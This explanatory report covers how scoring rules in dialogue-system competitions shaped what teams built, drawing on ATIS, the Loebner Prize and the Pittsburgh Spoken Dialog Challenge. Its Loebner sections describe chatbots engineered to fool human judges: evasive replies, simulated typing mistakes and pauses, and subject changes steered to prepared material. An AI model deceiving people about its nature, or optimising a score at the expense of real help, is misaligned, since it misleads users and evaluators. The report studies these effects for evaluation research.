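# Shared-task competitions for dialogue systems: how ongoing human evaluation and fixed evaluation sets shape what teams optimise

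## What a dialogue competition is and how it scores entries

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language, by text or speech, such as a telephone booking line, voice assistant or chatbot. Since 1990 researchers have compared these programs in public competitions. Organisers set a problem, teams build systems for it, and the entries are ranked using a common scoring procedure. Teams usually know the procedure in advance and may spend months preparing for it, so the scoring can influence the kind of system they build.

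Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, distinguish task-oriented, conversational and question-answering systems. Scoring differs most between task-oriented systems and conversational ones, which much of the literature calls open-domain. A task-oriented system helps its user do something, such as book a table, and an organiser can count how often the booking succeeds. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) discuss Amazon's chatbot competition for universities in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*. They describe an open-domain chatbot as having no explicit goal beyond an enjoyable or interesting conversation, and they count this among the main obstacles to evaluating one.

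Standards also depend on the system's purpose. In a restaurant-booking system, correct and relevant replies matter most and a little dullness is acceptable, but a chit-chat system fails if it bores people. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) use this contrast in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* to argue that no single definition of good dialogue fits every application.

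### How a shared task runs

Researchers call this kind of competition a shared task because the organisers give every team the same problem, data and scoring procedure. Shared tasks are common across language processing. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports 67 at three major conferences in 2020.

The organisers first release data, typically recorded conversations. Teams then train and adjust their systems, checking progress on a development set, which is data they may use to measure a system while still building it. The organisers do the final scoring on a held-out test set, fixed data that the teams cannot see beforehand. A team that tries many variants on the development set will keep some that did well there by luck, and scoring them on new data should reveal this. Each team submits its system's output on the test set or gives the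 organisers the system to run. The organisers then publish a ranking and an overview paper, and most teams write a description of what they built.

Respondents to the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues complained of late data, too little time for some phases, and organisers who changed the metric halfway through. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) see competition as a way to attract participants to research, but warn that the two can conflict.

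### What the organisers have to decide

Organisers must choose between recorded and live conversations. In static evaluation, the system replies to a recorded conversation and is scored on that reply. In interactive evaluation, it takes part in a whole conversation, which is then scored. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference formally. A static test is a fixed list of pairs (h, y), where h is a conversation history and y is a target reply. In an interactive test, the user's next message q comes from a probability distribution P(q | h, r), so it depends on both the history and the system's own reply r. A test with a long recorded history is still static, because the system's reply cannot change what comes next.

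Static evaluation is cheaper and gives every system the same inputs. But even a human rater reading an excerpt can only estimate how satisfied the person in the conversation would be, as *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) points out. Live conversations avoid this problem, but one system may happen to get harder users than its rival, so organisers need many conversations to even out such luck.

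Either people or programs can rate the entries. An automatic metric is a score that a program computes, with or without a human-written reference reply to compare against. It is cheap to run and gives the same score every time. People understand the conversation better, but Mehri and colleagues note in their workshop report that human ratings of the same utterance can differ significantly, and that one annotator's scores may shift with mood. They still judged people far more accurate than the metrics of 2022. Since then, large language models (LLMs), the programs behind present-day chatbots, have also become common raters. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

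Human raters also have different motives. Crowdworkers earn money per task through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, volunteers want to help with the test, and real users want the conversation itself. Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, preferred unpaid users for live conversations because paid ones may do only the minimum that earns the fee. (DSTC is a series of shared tasks that began in 2013 as the Dialog State Tracking Challenge and was later renamed the Dialog System Technology Challenge.) In their track, members of the public talked with the systems, and crowdworkers later read the transcripts and scored them. In Amazon's contest, the person who had just finished the conversation rated it.

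A program can score everything a system produces, but people usually rate only a small random sample. For the recorded-conversation half of the DSTC9 track, the organisers sampled 30 pairs of context and reply during the contest and gave each pair to three annotators. For the final ranking, they used the same 100 contexts for every system. Smaller samples make it harder to distinguish systems of similar quality. If the ratings of individual replies have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, an average over 30 replies has a standard error of about 0.18 points, and an average over 100 replies about 0.10. Two systems closer together than that can easily swap places on another sample. Using the same contexts for every system helps because none gains from an easier sample.

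Finally, organisers decide whether to reveal scores only at the end or while teams are still building. A running leaderboard of automatic scores costs little. Ongoing human evaluation, in which teams receive people's ratings during the competition, costs much more. The DSTC9 organisers paid for it because they feared that teams relying on a poor automatic metric would make their systems worse by human judgement. They used the development data for the running leaderboard and kept the test data for the final evaluation. Teams in Amazon's competition received star ratings and free-form comments from users throughout.

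Besides costing money, frequent feedback makes it easier to overfit the test. Teams learn from each score about both dialogue in general and the particular test, so a team that submits often enough can fit its system to the test without seeing the test's contents.

### Why dialogue is hard to score

Many replies to the same message can be right. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) give the example of a caller who tells an emergency operator about a break-in. The recorded operator asks when it happened. Asking whether anyone was hurt would be just as appropriate, but a metric that counts words shared with the recorded reply would score it very low. Such metrics can also favour bland replies made of common words, such as "I don't know".

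Adding more reference replies brings automatic scores closer to human ratings, up to a point. The same researchers had crowdworkers write four extra replies for each of 6,740 contexts, then scored a system's reply against whichever reference it matched best. On 500 replies that people had also rated, the rank correlation between human ratings and METEOR, a word-overlap metric, rose from 0.11 to 0.22, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. METEOR was still a poor substitute for human raters. Nobody can write down every good reply to an open-ended remark, so later metrics often drop the references and estimate directly whether a reply suits its context.

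Each turn in a conversation also depends on the turns before it. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from systems that answer a series of questions about a text. In the recorded conversation, a person asks for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, is told "Punch in the Face", and then asks, "How did it fare?" The system under test instead replies to the first question that it cannot answer, so "it" in the next question refers to nothing. A live user would have asked something else, but the recorded question stays the same.

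An organiser with recorded data can handle this in two ways, and both distort the test. The organiser can put the human's correct answer back into the history before the next question, but then the system's mistake doesn't affect the rest of the conversation. Alternatively, the organiser can leave the system's own answer in place, which makes some later questions invalid. The researchers found that this invalidated 23% of the questions in 100 conversations with the best of their four systems. In some cases, the system had given a different but correct answer to an open question.

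The choice can change which system wins. The researchers also collected 1,446 live conversations and had people judge the answers. With the correct answers restored, the recorded test placed GraphFlow above a simpler system built on the language model BERT, by 64.9 to 63.2 on a word-overlap score. The human judges reversed the order, marking 81.0% of GraphFlow's answers correct against 82.6% for the BERT system. GraphFlow led under both methods on questions that the text could answer, so the reversal came from the unanswerable ones. These were more common in the live conversations than in the recordings, so the recorded test gave too little weight to how well systems handled them.

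### The score as a target

A competition score measures the systems, but it is also what their builders are trying to raise. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning about this: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks had adopted certain monetary metrics as targets, and that in most cases the metric's relationship with inflation then broke down.

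Researchers may check a metric against human opinion on today's systems and find good agreement. Competition teams then build new systems to score well on that metric. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) observes that the agreement may no longer hold for these new systems, because the original check covered different ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the score further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal, which is roughly how often very large errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the simplifying assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and find that this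 does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. In a dialogue contest, the concern is a scoring rule that occasionally gives a terrible conversation a superb mark, because determined optimisation will tend to find those cases.

A score can therefore rise for three reasons. The systems may have improved in ways that would show on any sensible test of the same ability. They may have come to fit the peculiarities of this test, such as the usual length of its reference replies or the tastes of its raters. Or the teams may have shifted their effort towards what the test covers and away from everything else. For example, a contest that scores single replies does not reward staying consistent over twenty turns or recovering from a misunderstanding, so a team short of time has good reason to leave those for later.

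Schools have dealt with this problem for longer. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) separate meaningful gains from inflated ones and classify kinds of test preparation by their likely effects. In Education Week (2008), Daniel Koretz compared a test to an opinion poll because it samples a small part of a large domain. This does little harm when the stakes are low, but high stakes give teachers a strong incentive to concentrate on the sampled part, and scores inflate even if every question is a good one. Dialogue contests create much the same incentive, though the comparison is imperfect because a research team may openly treat a contest as a narrow exercise.

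In a 2017 survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 66% of respondents who had taken part in shared tasks said they tended to tune their systems towards the evaluation metric rather than the real-world application, and 40% said they always did. Several added that they had entered to win. The respondents were volunteers from across language processing, and few of the contests they named involved dialogue. Their answers also don't show how much of the resulting gain in scores failed to carry over to real use.

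### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that a scoring procedure changed what teams built is a report in which a team says they chose a component because it would raise their score. A suspicious ranking alone is not enough. But the reports are incomplete. In a review of about 100 shared tasks, Nissim and colleagues found that roughly 9% of teams published no system description, and they suspected that participants are less eager to write about ad hoc tricks, so a report that mentions no tuning is weak evidence that none took place.

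Submission logs record each version's submission time and score, so a reader can see whether a team kept the changes that raised its score and dropped the rest. The logs cannot show whether those changes also improved the conversation.

Detecting over-optimisation requires two scores for the same system, such as a development score and a held-out score, or an automatic score and a human one. Mehri and colleagues cite a comparison of automatic metrics in which many did disproportionately well on the datasets their own developers had used, and they infer that researchers often over-optimise for those datasets unintentionally. A gap between the two scores can also have other causes. The held-out data may be harder, or the metric may have disagreed with human ratings before anyone tried to exploit it. A gap that widens as teams keep optimising is therefore much better evidence than a gap measured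 once.

The cleanest test of how scoring rules affect what teams build would give comparable teams the same task under different rules and compare their systems. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes the corresponding standard for American schools, which is to estimate the effect of a testing policy against a counterfactual policy with less testing. Dialogue competitions rarely allow such a comparison. A competition normally runs once, under one set of rules, and splitting the entrants between two scoring procedures would remove the common ranking they entered for. Comparing one year's edition with the next is easier, but the data, the entrants and the underlying language technology have usually changed along with the scoring.

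## Recorded queries and live judges: ATIS and the Loebner Prize, from 1990

Two competitions of the early 1990s scored conversation with computers in very different ways. In the US government's ATIS evaluations, systems answered recorded questions about air travel, and a program checked the answers against a database. At the Loebner Prize, members of the public chatted with programs and with hidden people, then ranked them by how human they seemed. Participants in both wrote frankly about what the scoring encouraged them to build.

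### From a spoken question to a score

ATIS (Air Travel Information System) was the common task of a speech research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The systems answered spoken questions about flights, fares and aircraft by querying an airline database. When the organisers designed the task in 1990, researchers had no agreed notation for the meaning of a sentence, so nobody could score a system's understanding directly. The organisers instead scored the rows a system retrieved from the database, as Hirschman, Bates and colleagues explain in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* (1993).

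The test data began as live conversations. At AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and SRI, people worked through travel-planning problems by talking to a data-collection system, in which a human sometimes did part of the machine's work. The sites sent their recordings to the US standards agency NIST, which kept back about a fifth of the utterances as a pool for the held-out test set. Annotators then put each test utterance into one of three classes:

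- Class A utterances make sense on their own, such as a request for all flights from Atlanta to Denver before 11.
- Class D utterances depend on something earlier, such as "Show me the cheapest one."
- Class X utterances have no reference answer in the database, so they did not count towards the score.

For every class A or D utterance, the annotators produced a minimal and a maximal reference answer. A program called the comparator marked a system's answer correct if it contained every row of the minimal answer and no more than the maximal answer allowed. The upper limit stopped a system from passing by listing the whole timetable. The Principles of Interpretation, a document of about ten pages, defined vague phrases such as "mid-afternoon", and the organisers froze it several months before each test. After the test, sites could dispute a transcription, a class or a reference answer.

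The test of November 1992 contained 1,002 utterances from 37 speakers. The final count was 427 in class A, 247 in class D and 328 in class X, so nearly a third of the utterances did not affect the score. Class X made up 17% of the utterances from MIT and more than 55% of those from AT&T, although NIST had picked about 200 from each site to balance the test.

The first trial, in June 1990, covered even less, using only class A questions in written form. Systems answered roughly 50 to 60% of them correctly. Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues (1990) equated this with 30 to 40% of all the data in *Beyond Class A*. They wanted to add follow-up questions, and proposed giving each system the answer that the original user had seen, so that one mistake would not affect its answer to the next question.

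That would have given the teams something close to the correct answer. The proposal acknowledged the risk of cheating, but pointed out that the ATIS tests already relied on honesty, since nothing else stopped teams from looking at the test sentences. If the organisers wanted more protection, they could add a few rows to the displayed answer or remove a few, so that a system that copied it would fail.

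By 1992 systems had to process whole recorded dialogues in their original order, with no labels showing which utterances needed context. This was much harder than answering isolated questions, but the evaluation was still static. If the data-collection system had misrecognised a user's request, the recording might contain several repeats of it, and the system being tested had to process them all even if it had understood the request the first time.

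### What the error rule rewarded

A system that is unsure what the user said can guess or admit that it does not understand. The ATIS organisers believed that in some applications a wrong answer might be worse than none, so they counted it twice:

weighted error = (number unanswered) + 2 × (number wrong)

The rule determines when a system should guess. Suppose a candidate answer has probability p of being correct, and the penalty is w for a wrong answer, 1 for no answer and 0 for a right one. The expected penalty for answering is w(1 − p), so the system should answer only when w(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/w. With w = 2, the threshold is 0.5, so a team that wanted the best score had to make its system withhold any answer that was more likely wrong than right.

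Sites also used a score, which was the percentage of queries answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Price, Hirschman and colleagues (1992) note in *Subject-Based Evaluation Measures for Interactive Spoken Language Systems* that this is equivalent to the weighted error. If C, I and N are the percentages correct, incorrect and unanswered, then C + I + N = 100, so the weighted error N + 2I equals 100 − (C − I), or 100 minus the score.

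The weight of 2 was a judgement about harm, and a later user study suggested that it was too high, at least for one system. Hirschman and colleagues report that users of that system noticed 90% of its errors before making their next query. The remaining 10% took up several turns, and the estimated weight fell to 1.25. This figure is consistent with a noticed error being as harmful as an unanswered query and an unnoticed one being about 3.5 times as harmful, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 1.25.

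With a weight of 1.25, the threshold for answering falls from a 50% chance of being right to a 20% chance. A system tuned to the official rule would withhold every answer between those thresholds, although by this estimate users would have been better off seeing them. The estimate depends on how easily people can spot a mistake, so it would not apply to a system whose misunderstandings were harder to notice.

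### A cautious parser against a bold one

MIT had two versions of its ATIS system that differed only in how much of a sentence they had to analyse before answering. The "full parse" version needed the whole sentence, while the "robust parse" version answered from the parts it understood and so made more mistakes. Polifroni, Hirschman and colleagues (1992), in *Experiments in Evaluating Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, compared how well the two helped people solve problems.

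Fifteen subjects, nearly all of them new to the system, worked through the same four travel scenarios in the same order. Eight used the robust parser for the first two scenarios and the full parser for the rest, and the other seven used the parsers in the reverse order. Two scenarios were easy, needing about three queries each, and the researchers designed the other two to need 10 to 15. Every scenario had a single correct solution, which the subject had to report. Two developers then read the logs and judged each of the system's answers. They agreed completely 92% of the time before settling their differences.

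| | All scenarios, full parser | All scenarios, robust parser | Scenario 4, full parser | Scenario 4, robust parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios solved correctly | 70% | 90% | 38% | 71% |
| Queries answered correctly | 48% | 75% | 51% | 71% |
| Queries answered incorrectly | 1% | 18% | 0% | 22% |
| Queries left unanswered | 51% | 6% | 49% | 6% |
| Score (correct minus incorrect) | 47 | 57 | 51 | 49 |

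Over all four scenarios, the robust parser scored better and its users were more successful. In five sessions with the full parser, the user gave up without offering any solution. The system gave no wrong answers in those sessions, but it left a very large number of queries unanswered. Of the ten subjects who gave an opinion on the two versions, five preferred the robust parser, one preferred the full parser and four had no preference.

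In scenario 4, a hard problem about fares, the full parser scored higher than the robust parser, 51 to 49, but only 38% of its users found the right fare, against 71% of the robust parser's users. The full parser scores higher only when the error weight is above roughly 1.95, which is just below the official value. With a weight of 1.25, the robust parser would have won, with a weighted error of about 34 against the full parser's 49.

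The evidence from scenario 4 is thin. Given how the researchers divided the subjects, the percentages correspond to five successes among seven people and three among eight. Polifroni and colleagues considered these data anomalous because the scenario confused people about fare restrictions and what counted as a solution. In this scenario, the robust parser also interpreted the "about two" in "about two hundred dollars" as a time of day, which sent several conversations badly off course. The experiment shows that the official score could rank two systems in the opposite order from their users' success rates, but not how often this happened.

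### What the ATIS scoring discouraged

Participants wrote the most critical accounts of the scoring. Price and colleagues, including researchers at the competing sites SRI and MIT, said that pressure for a single automatic score had encouraged builders to use strategies that maximised it. They did not name the systems or say how many teams had done this, but they gave examples of what the rules favoured.

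In one example, a user asks for flights from Boston to Dallas tomorrow on a wide-body aircraft. The system replies that it didn't understand the last part and lists all of tomorrow's flights on that route. The reply is honest and quite useful, but the comparator could mark it wrong because it contains too many flights. In another example, a user asks for flights to Boston that arrive before 7 a.m. without saying where the trip begins. A system that lists arrivals from every city would typically get full credit. If the system instead asks where the user is leaving from, the exchange is excluded from the evaluation, because the user's next remark answers a question that other systems may never have asked.

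The organisers had looked for ways to include such exchanges. They considered requiring every system to respond identically, but rejected this because it would have stifled experiments. They also considered making each system keep track of what the data-collection system had said to the user, but some sites found that too burdensome. The only option left was to exclude interactive dialogue from the test.

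In their 1993 report, Hirschman and colleagues concluded that the method "actively discourages experimentation with mixed initiative", meaning conversations in which either side can take the lead. Only a database answer could be correct, so the comparator counted any question from the system as wrong. Under the weighted error rule, a system that asked "Where are you departing from?" was penalised twice as heavily as one that said nothing. This went against the programme's purpose, which was to help people and computers solve problems together.

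The comparator could also give credit for a misunderstanding. Polifroni and colleagues describe a test question about a flight from Pittsburgh to Baltimore "by six seat airplane". The system took "by six" to mean before 6 a.m. and reported that no flights matched. No flights matched the real question either, so the comparator marked the answer correct. In another case, it marked an answer wrong because the system found 279 flights instead of 278, having counted a connecting flight shared by two airlines differently. The MIT researchers complained that builders could spend considerable time on the form of an answer, which had little to do with understanding language.

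By 1993, several sites' demonstration systems had begun to differ from the ones they entered in the benchmark. Price and colleagues explain that, for a user experiment, SRI tuned its speech recogniser to respond in about two and a half times the length of the utterance. This faster version considered fewer possible interpretations and made more word errors than the benchmark version. The benchmark did not score speed, so teams had no reason to sacrifice accuracy for it there, but someone waiting at a terminal might well prefer the faster system.

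Several sites maintained separate systems for the test and for live users, which made the benchmark itself harder to check. The organisers had planned to check the comparator's scores against human judgements of live sessions, but these sites no longer had a single system that could both talk to users and produce answers in the comparator's format. The separate systems are better evidence that the benchmark affected engineering than general complaints about incentives are. However, some of the difference between the systems came from the required answer format, and the organisers did not measure how much came from teams pursuing higher scores.

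The participants wanted to keep the benchmark. The MIT group credited it with letting sites compare methods directly and borrow each other's ideas, which had led to rapid progress. Hirschman and colleagues thought it remarkable that ten pages of rules could settle the interpretation of some 10,000 utterances, and two new sites could join in November 1992 because the procedure was so explicit. Both groups wanted to add a test that involved users.

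### Bringing users back in

The ATIS organisers tried an evaluation with live users in October 1992. Five systems took part, four with speech and one with typed input. Each site recruited eight subjects, who each worked on four travel problems with known solutions. The organisers recorded how long people took and whether they solved the problem, and gave them a satisfaction questionnaire. Evaluators also read the logs and judged each response. They could mark an answer as partially correct, or a system's question as appropriate, so a helpful clarification no longer counted as an error.

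Any two evaluators agreed about 90% of the time, and reading the log of one scenario took them only 5 to 15 minutes. Developers found the logs useful for locating problems in their systems' dialogue. But the trial could not rank the systems reliably. Each site had tested its own system on its own small group of people, so differences in the results might have come from the users rather than the systems. Some subjects also ignored the instructions or reported the wrong information, which made completion rates hard to calculate. The organisers considered having the same people try every system, but this would have meant moving all the systems to one site and controlling for the order in which people used the systems and scenarios.

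DARPA's next travel-planning programme, Communicator, relied on live callers from the start. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) describes two rounds. In 2000, recruited subjects called each of nine systems over nine days and produced 662 dialogues. In 2001, the organisers kept eight systems available by telephone for six months and collected 1,242 dialogues. They assigned each frequent traveller to a single system, so that people could get used to it, and had them plan both real and invented trips. This was closer to normal use but lost the advantage of having the same people judge every system.

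After each call, the user filled in a survey that gave a satisfaction score from 5 to 25. The researchers used linear regression to estimate which measurable features of a call were associated with satisfaction. In 2000, completing the task had the largest coefficient (0.43). In 2001, its coefficient was 0.32, smaller in magnitude than those for the length of the call (−0.44) and the number of words per system turn (0.41). These features explained 38% of the variation in satisfaction in 2000 and 27% in 2001. Speech recognition and task completion both improved between the two rounds.

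Such a model can help developers decide what to investigate, but it would be a poor target to optimise. Users in 2001 were more satisfied with systems that said more per turn, possibly because those turns contained more information. A team that padded its system's replies to raise the predicted satisfaction could easily have annoyed callers. The model also left most of the variation in satisfaction unexplained, so it could not safely replace the survey.

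### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded his prize to put the Turing test into practice. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a judge converse by text with a person and a computer and try to tell which was which. The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was a referee there, describes it in detail in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

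The organising committee knew that no program of the time could cope with free conversation, so it restricted the test. Each program and each hidden person would discuss only one topic, and the judges had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee chose ten judges with no special expertise in computer science from people who had answered a newspaper advertisement.

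Each judge talked to every terminal for about seven minutes and then ranked them from least to most human. The program with the best average rank won $1,500, and Loebner had reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test in a later year. Judges also drew a line across their ranking to separate the computers from the people, but the line did not affect the prize. Since Loebner insisted on an award every year, a program could win without being convincing, as long as it seemed more human than the other programs.

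Six programs and two people took part. On average, the judges ranked both people above all the programs. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won, and five of the ten judges classified it as human. Three judges mistook one of the people for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

The judges mistook programs for people eight times, but Shieber thought that equipment failures might account for one or two of those mistakes. The failures had removed two of the four people who were supposed to take part, leaving only the minimum of two that the judges had been told to expect. A judge who followed the instructions and mistook a person for a computer therefore also had to label a program human.

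Weintraub's program used much the same methods as ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It picked out keywords to trigger stock remarks and repeated the judge's sentences with the pronouns changed. When a judge mentioned the bad weather, claimed to be ready for some fun and asked for a joke, the program gave a stock line about the weather and asked why the judge needed to say so. On most topics, a reply like this would have looked like a failure to understand, but on the topic of whimsy it could pass for a joke.

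Shieber called the tactic "PARRY's finesse", after the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's simulation of a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read PARRY's conversations could not tell them from those of real patients. Critics said this was because unresponsive answers are normal in paranoid patients. Weintraub's choice of whimsy as a topic similarly made his program's changes of subject seem normal.

The ban on trickery also protected the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rules forbade both. Shieber concluded that Weintraub had found a loophole in the rules and exploited it so elegantly that he deserved to win.

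Lecture notes from the University of Rochester give another reason why humour worked on lay judges. The public expected computers to be literal-minded and logical, so a frivolous reply seemed human. If that is right, the tactic depended on the judges as well as the rules, and should have worked less well as people got to know chatbots.

### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

Shieber argued that a technology prize needs a clear purpose and a task just beyond what is currently possible. His model was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1959, when engineers already understood the basic science. A team won it in 1977. Passing the Turing test was much further out of reach, and he thought the progress needed to pass it could not show up as small yearly improvements in a contest.

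He illustrated this with an imaginary prize for flying, set in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, which is too soon to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the organiser announces that flight has made little progress. The second real contest, in December 1992, seemed to support his argument. The number of programs fell from six to three, and Shieber reports in a postscript that Weintraub won again with the same strategy, under the topic "men vs. women".

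His criticism also applied to contests with fixed data and exact scoring. DARPA's Message Understanding Conferences tested programs that extract information from texts, and he observed that entrants had been moving towards less sophisticated methods, such as keyword-spotting, because these suited the narrow task. He thought any test limited enough for the technology of the day would reward such tricks. He wanted a committee to give occasional prizes for important discoveries instead.

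Loebner's reply, *Why a Loebner Prize*, argued that an annual contest would let entrants work on long-term ideas, knowing they could compete when they were ready. It also argued that weak early winners would encourage others to try. Loebner defended even the attempt to fly with springs, since a serious effort might have advanced the study of elasticity and produced better carriages. He also considered it worthwhile in itself to hold a Turing test, because people had discussed the test for decades without trying it.

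Loebner was right that an annual contest does not prevent anyone from working slowly. But each year's prize went to the most human-seeming program entered, so a long-term project could win nothing until it beat programs built quickly. His other argument, that the work might prove useful in unexpected ways, is hard to test, since a benefit could always appear later. Shieber's prediction about tactics is easier to check because several entrants described how they had prepared.

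### Building for the judges

Michael Mauldin spent four years on the program he entered in the first three contests, and relied heavily on constant interaction with its users to improve it. Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, normally built systems that answered questions about a particular subject. According to *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996), when the 1995 contest dropped the restriction on topics, Whalen invented a barely literate cleaner who worked nights, so that the character would have an excuse for knowing nothing about books, newspapers or prime-time television. Whalen also gave the cleaner a story about being suspected of stealing a radio, hoping that judges would ask questions for which he had prepared answers.

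The judges mostly preferred to introduce their own topics. They agreed that Whalen's program had the best-defined personality but did not treat that as a sign of intelligence. They also disliked "I don't know" and were more comfortable with irrelevant replies. Weintraub's program, which specialised in such replies, took first place again. ATIS scoring penalised a wrong answer twice as much as an admission that the system did not understand, whereas a Loebner program did better to give an irrelevant reply than to admit that it did not know.

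Hutchens, an Australian programmer, set out to exploit these preferences in the 1996 contest. He gave himself one month to build a winning program, from analysis to testing, because he wanted to show that something was wrong with a contest that could be won that way. Before writing any code, he collected the transcripts of all the previous contests. He used them much as he would a development set, to learn what judges asked, how they tried to trick programs and what gave the programs away.

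Hutchens made sure that his program never repeated a sentence word for word, which was the most obvious giveaway. He noticed that longer replies seemed more human than curt ones, so he made it talk at length. He also read a magazine article by a human participant in the 1994 contest, who believed the judges had ranked him first because he had been irritable and rude. So Hutchens gave his program emotions and modelled its personality on his own.

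His program went through a series of fallbacks for each sentence that the judge typed:

1. It looked for keywords that matched a prepared reply it had not yet used.
2. If it found none, it checked for common tricks, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. Next it tried MegaHAL, a program that strung words together according to how often they followed each other in text, and kept the result only if it met certain criteria, such as containing at least two keywords.
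4. If that failed too, it put the judge's own words into one of several hundred templates to produce an evasive reply.

Hutchens's program also changed the subject from time to time, always to one he had written replies for. Judges could watch the messages appear letter by letter, so he simulated typing speed, pauses for thought and typing mistakes. None of this helped the program understand anything, and Hutchens did not claim that it did.

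Hutchens won, according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*. His account is the most direct evidence from either competition that scoring determined what an entrant built. It needs some allowance for his motives, since he was trying to make the contest look foolish. He also didn't build the whole program in that month, because MegaHAL, its most complicated part, already existed when he started.

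## From live callers to recorded corpora, 2010–2015

In the summer of 2010, people who phoned Pittsburgh's transit authority in the evening to ask about a bus reached one of three dialogue systems competing in the Spoken Dialog Challenge. The organisers judged each system by how many of its callers got a correct answer. Three years later, several of the same researchers started the Dialog State Tracking Challenge (DSTC) series, whose first three rounds had no live callers. Teams wrote programs that interpreted recorded calls, and the organisers compared the output with human labels. The new format attracted more than twice as many groups, but it could not show whether improving a component improved the conversation.

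### Bus times for Pittsburgh

The task came from Let's Go, a telephone system at Carnegie Mellon University that had given out bus times since March 2005 and answered more than 130,000 calls. The transit authority forwarded calls to it when the human call centre was closed. To look up a bus, a system needed the departure stop, the arrival stop and a time; a route number was optional. The organisers gave entrants the Let's Go software and years of its recorded calls. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) reports that four sites, including Carnegie Mellon, produced working systems, which it identifies only as SYS1 to SYS4.

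The organisers began with a control test, partly to protect the public from a bad system. Speech researchers from the participating sites phoned each system twice and worked through scenarios shown on a web page. The page used pictures more than words so that callers would choose their own phrasing. A graduate student had built SYS2 alone as a class project. It had connection faults and low task completion, and the organisers left it out of the live test.

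In July and August, each of the other three systems handled real calls for 14 days. The organisers switched systems every two days, so anyone who rang back the same day reached the same system. Annotators then reviewed the logs and counted a call as successful if the system gave the right schedule or correctly said that there was no such bus. They accepted stops within 15 minutes' walk and buses within an hour of the requested time. A call that ended without an answer counted as a failure, even though some callers may have hung up because their bus had arrived.

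| | SYS1 | SYS3 | SYS4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion, control test | 64.9% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Task completion, live test | 60.3% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| Word error rate, control test | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| Word error rate, live test | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Words per caller turn, live test | 2.22 less 0.07 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
| Average call length, live test | 111 s | 80 s | 126 s |

SYS3 led SYS4 by about 15 points in the control test and trailed it by about 7 in the live test. Each gap is roughly 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The live gap between SYS3 and SYS1 is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to show that they differ.

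Much of the change came from speech recognition. The word error rate measures how far the recogniser's transcript departs from what the caller said. SYS3 and SYS4 had nearly equal rates when the researchers called, but when the public called, SYS3's rate rose by almost 15 points and SYS4's by 8. Black and colleagues think the design of the dialogue probably contributed. SYS4 directed its callers most closely, asking for one piece of information at a time. Live callers used an average of 1.63 words per turn with SYS4, compared with 2.15 with SYS1 and 2.22 with SYS3. Short answers to narrow questions are easier to recognise. The researchers in the control test may have spoken in much the same way to every system.

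The breakdown of the calls shows where SYS3 did worse. When it gave live callers a bus time, it was right in 94% of cases, slightly more often than SYS4. But it told 30% of callers that it had no bus matching their request, and about 60% of those statements were wrong. About 18% of its callers were therefore wrongly told this, compared with 11% of SYS4's. That difference is nearly as large as the whole gap in task completion. Neither system had made this mistake in the control test.

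The organisers also found success hard to define. If a caller asks whether a bus runs from the current stop to the airport, "No" may be strictly correct, but mentioning a direct bus two blocks away would be more helpful. A system that learns by trial and error to maximise task success would gain no extra reward for mentioning that bus if both answers earned the same mark.

### Tracking what the user wants

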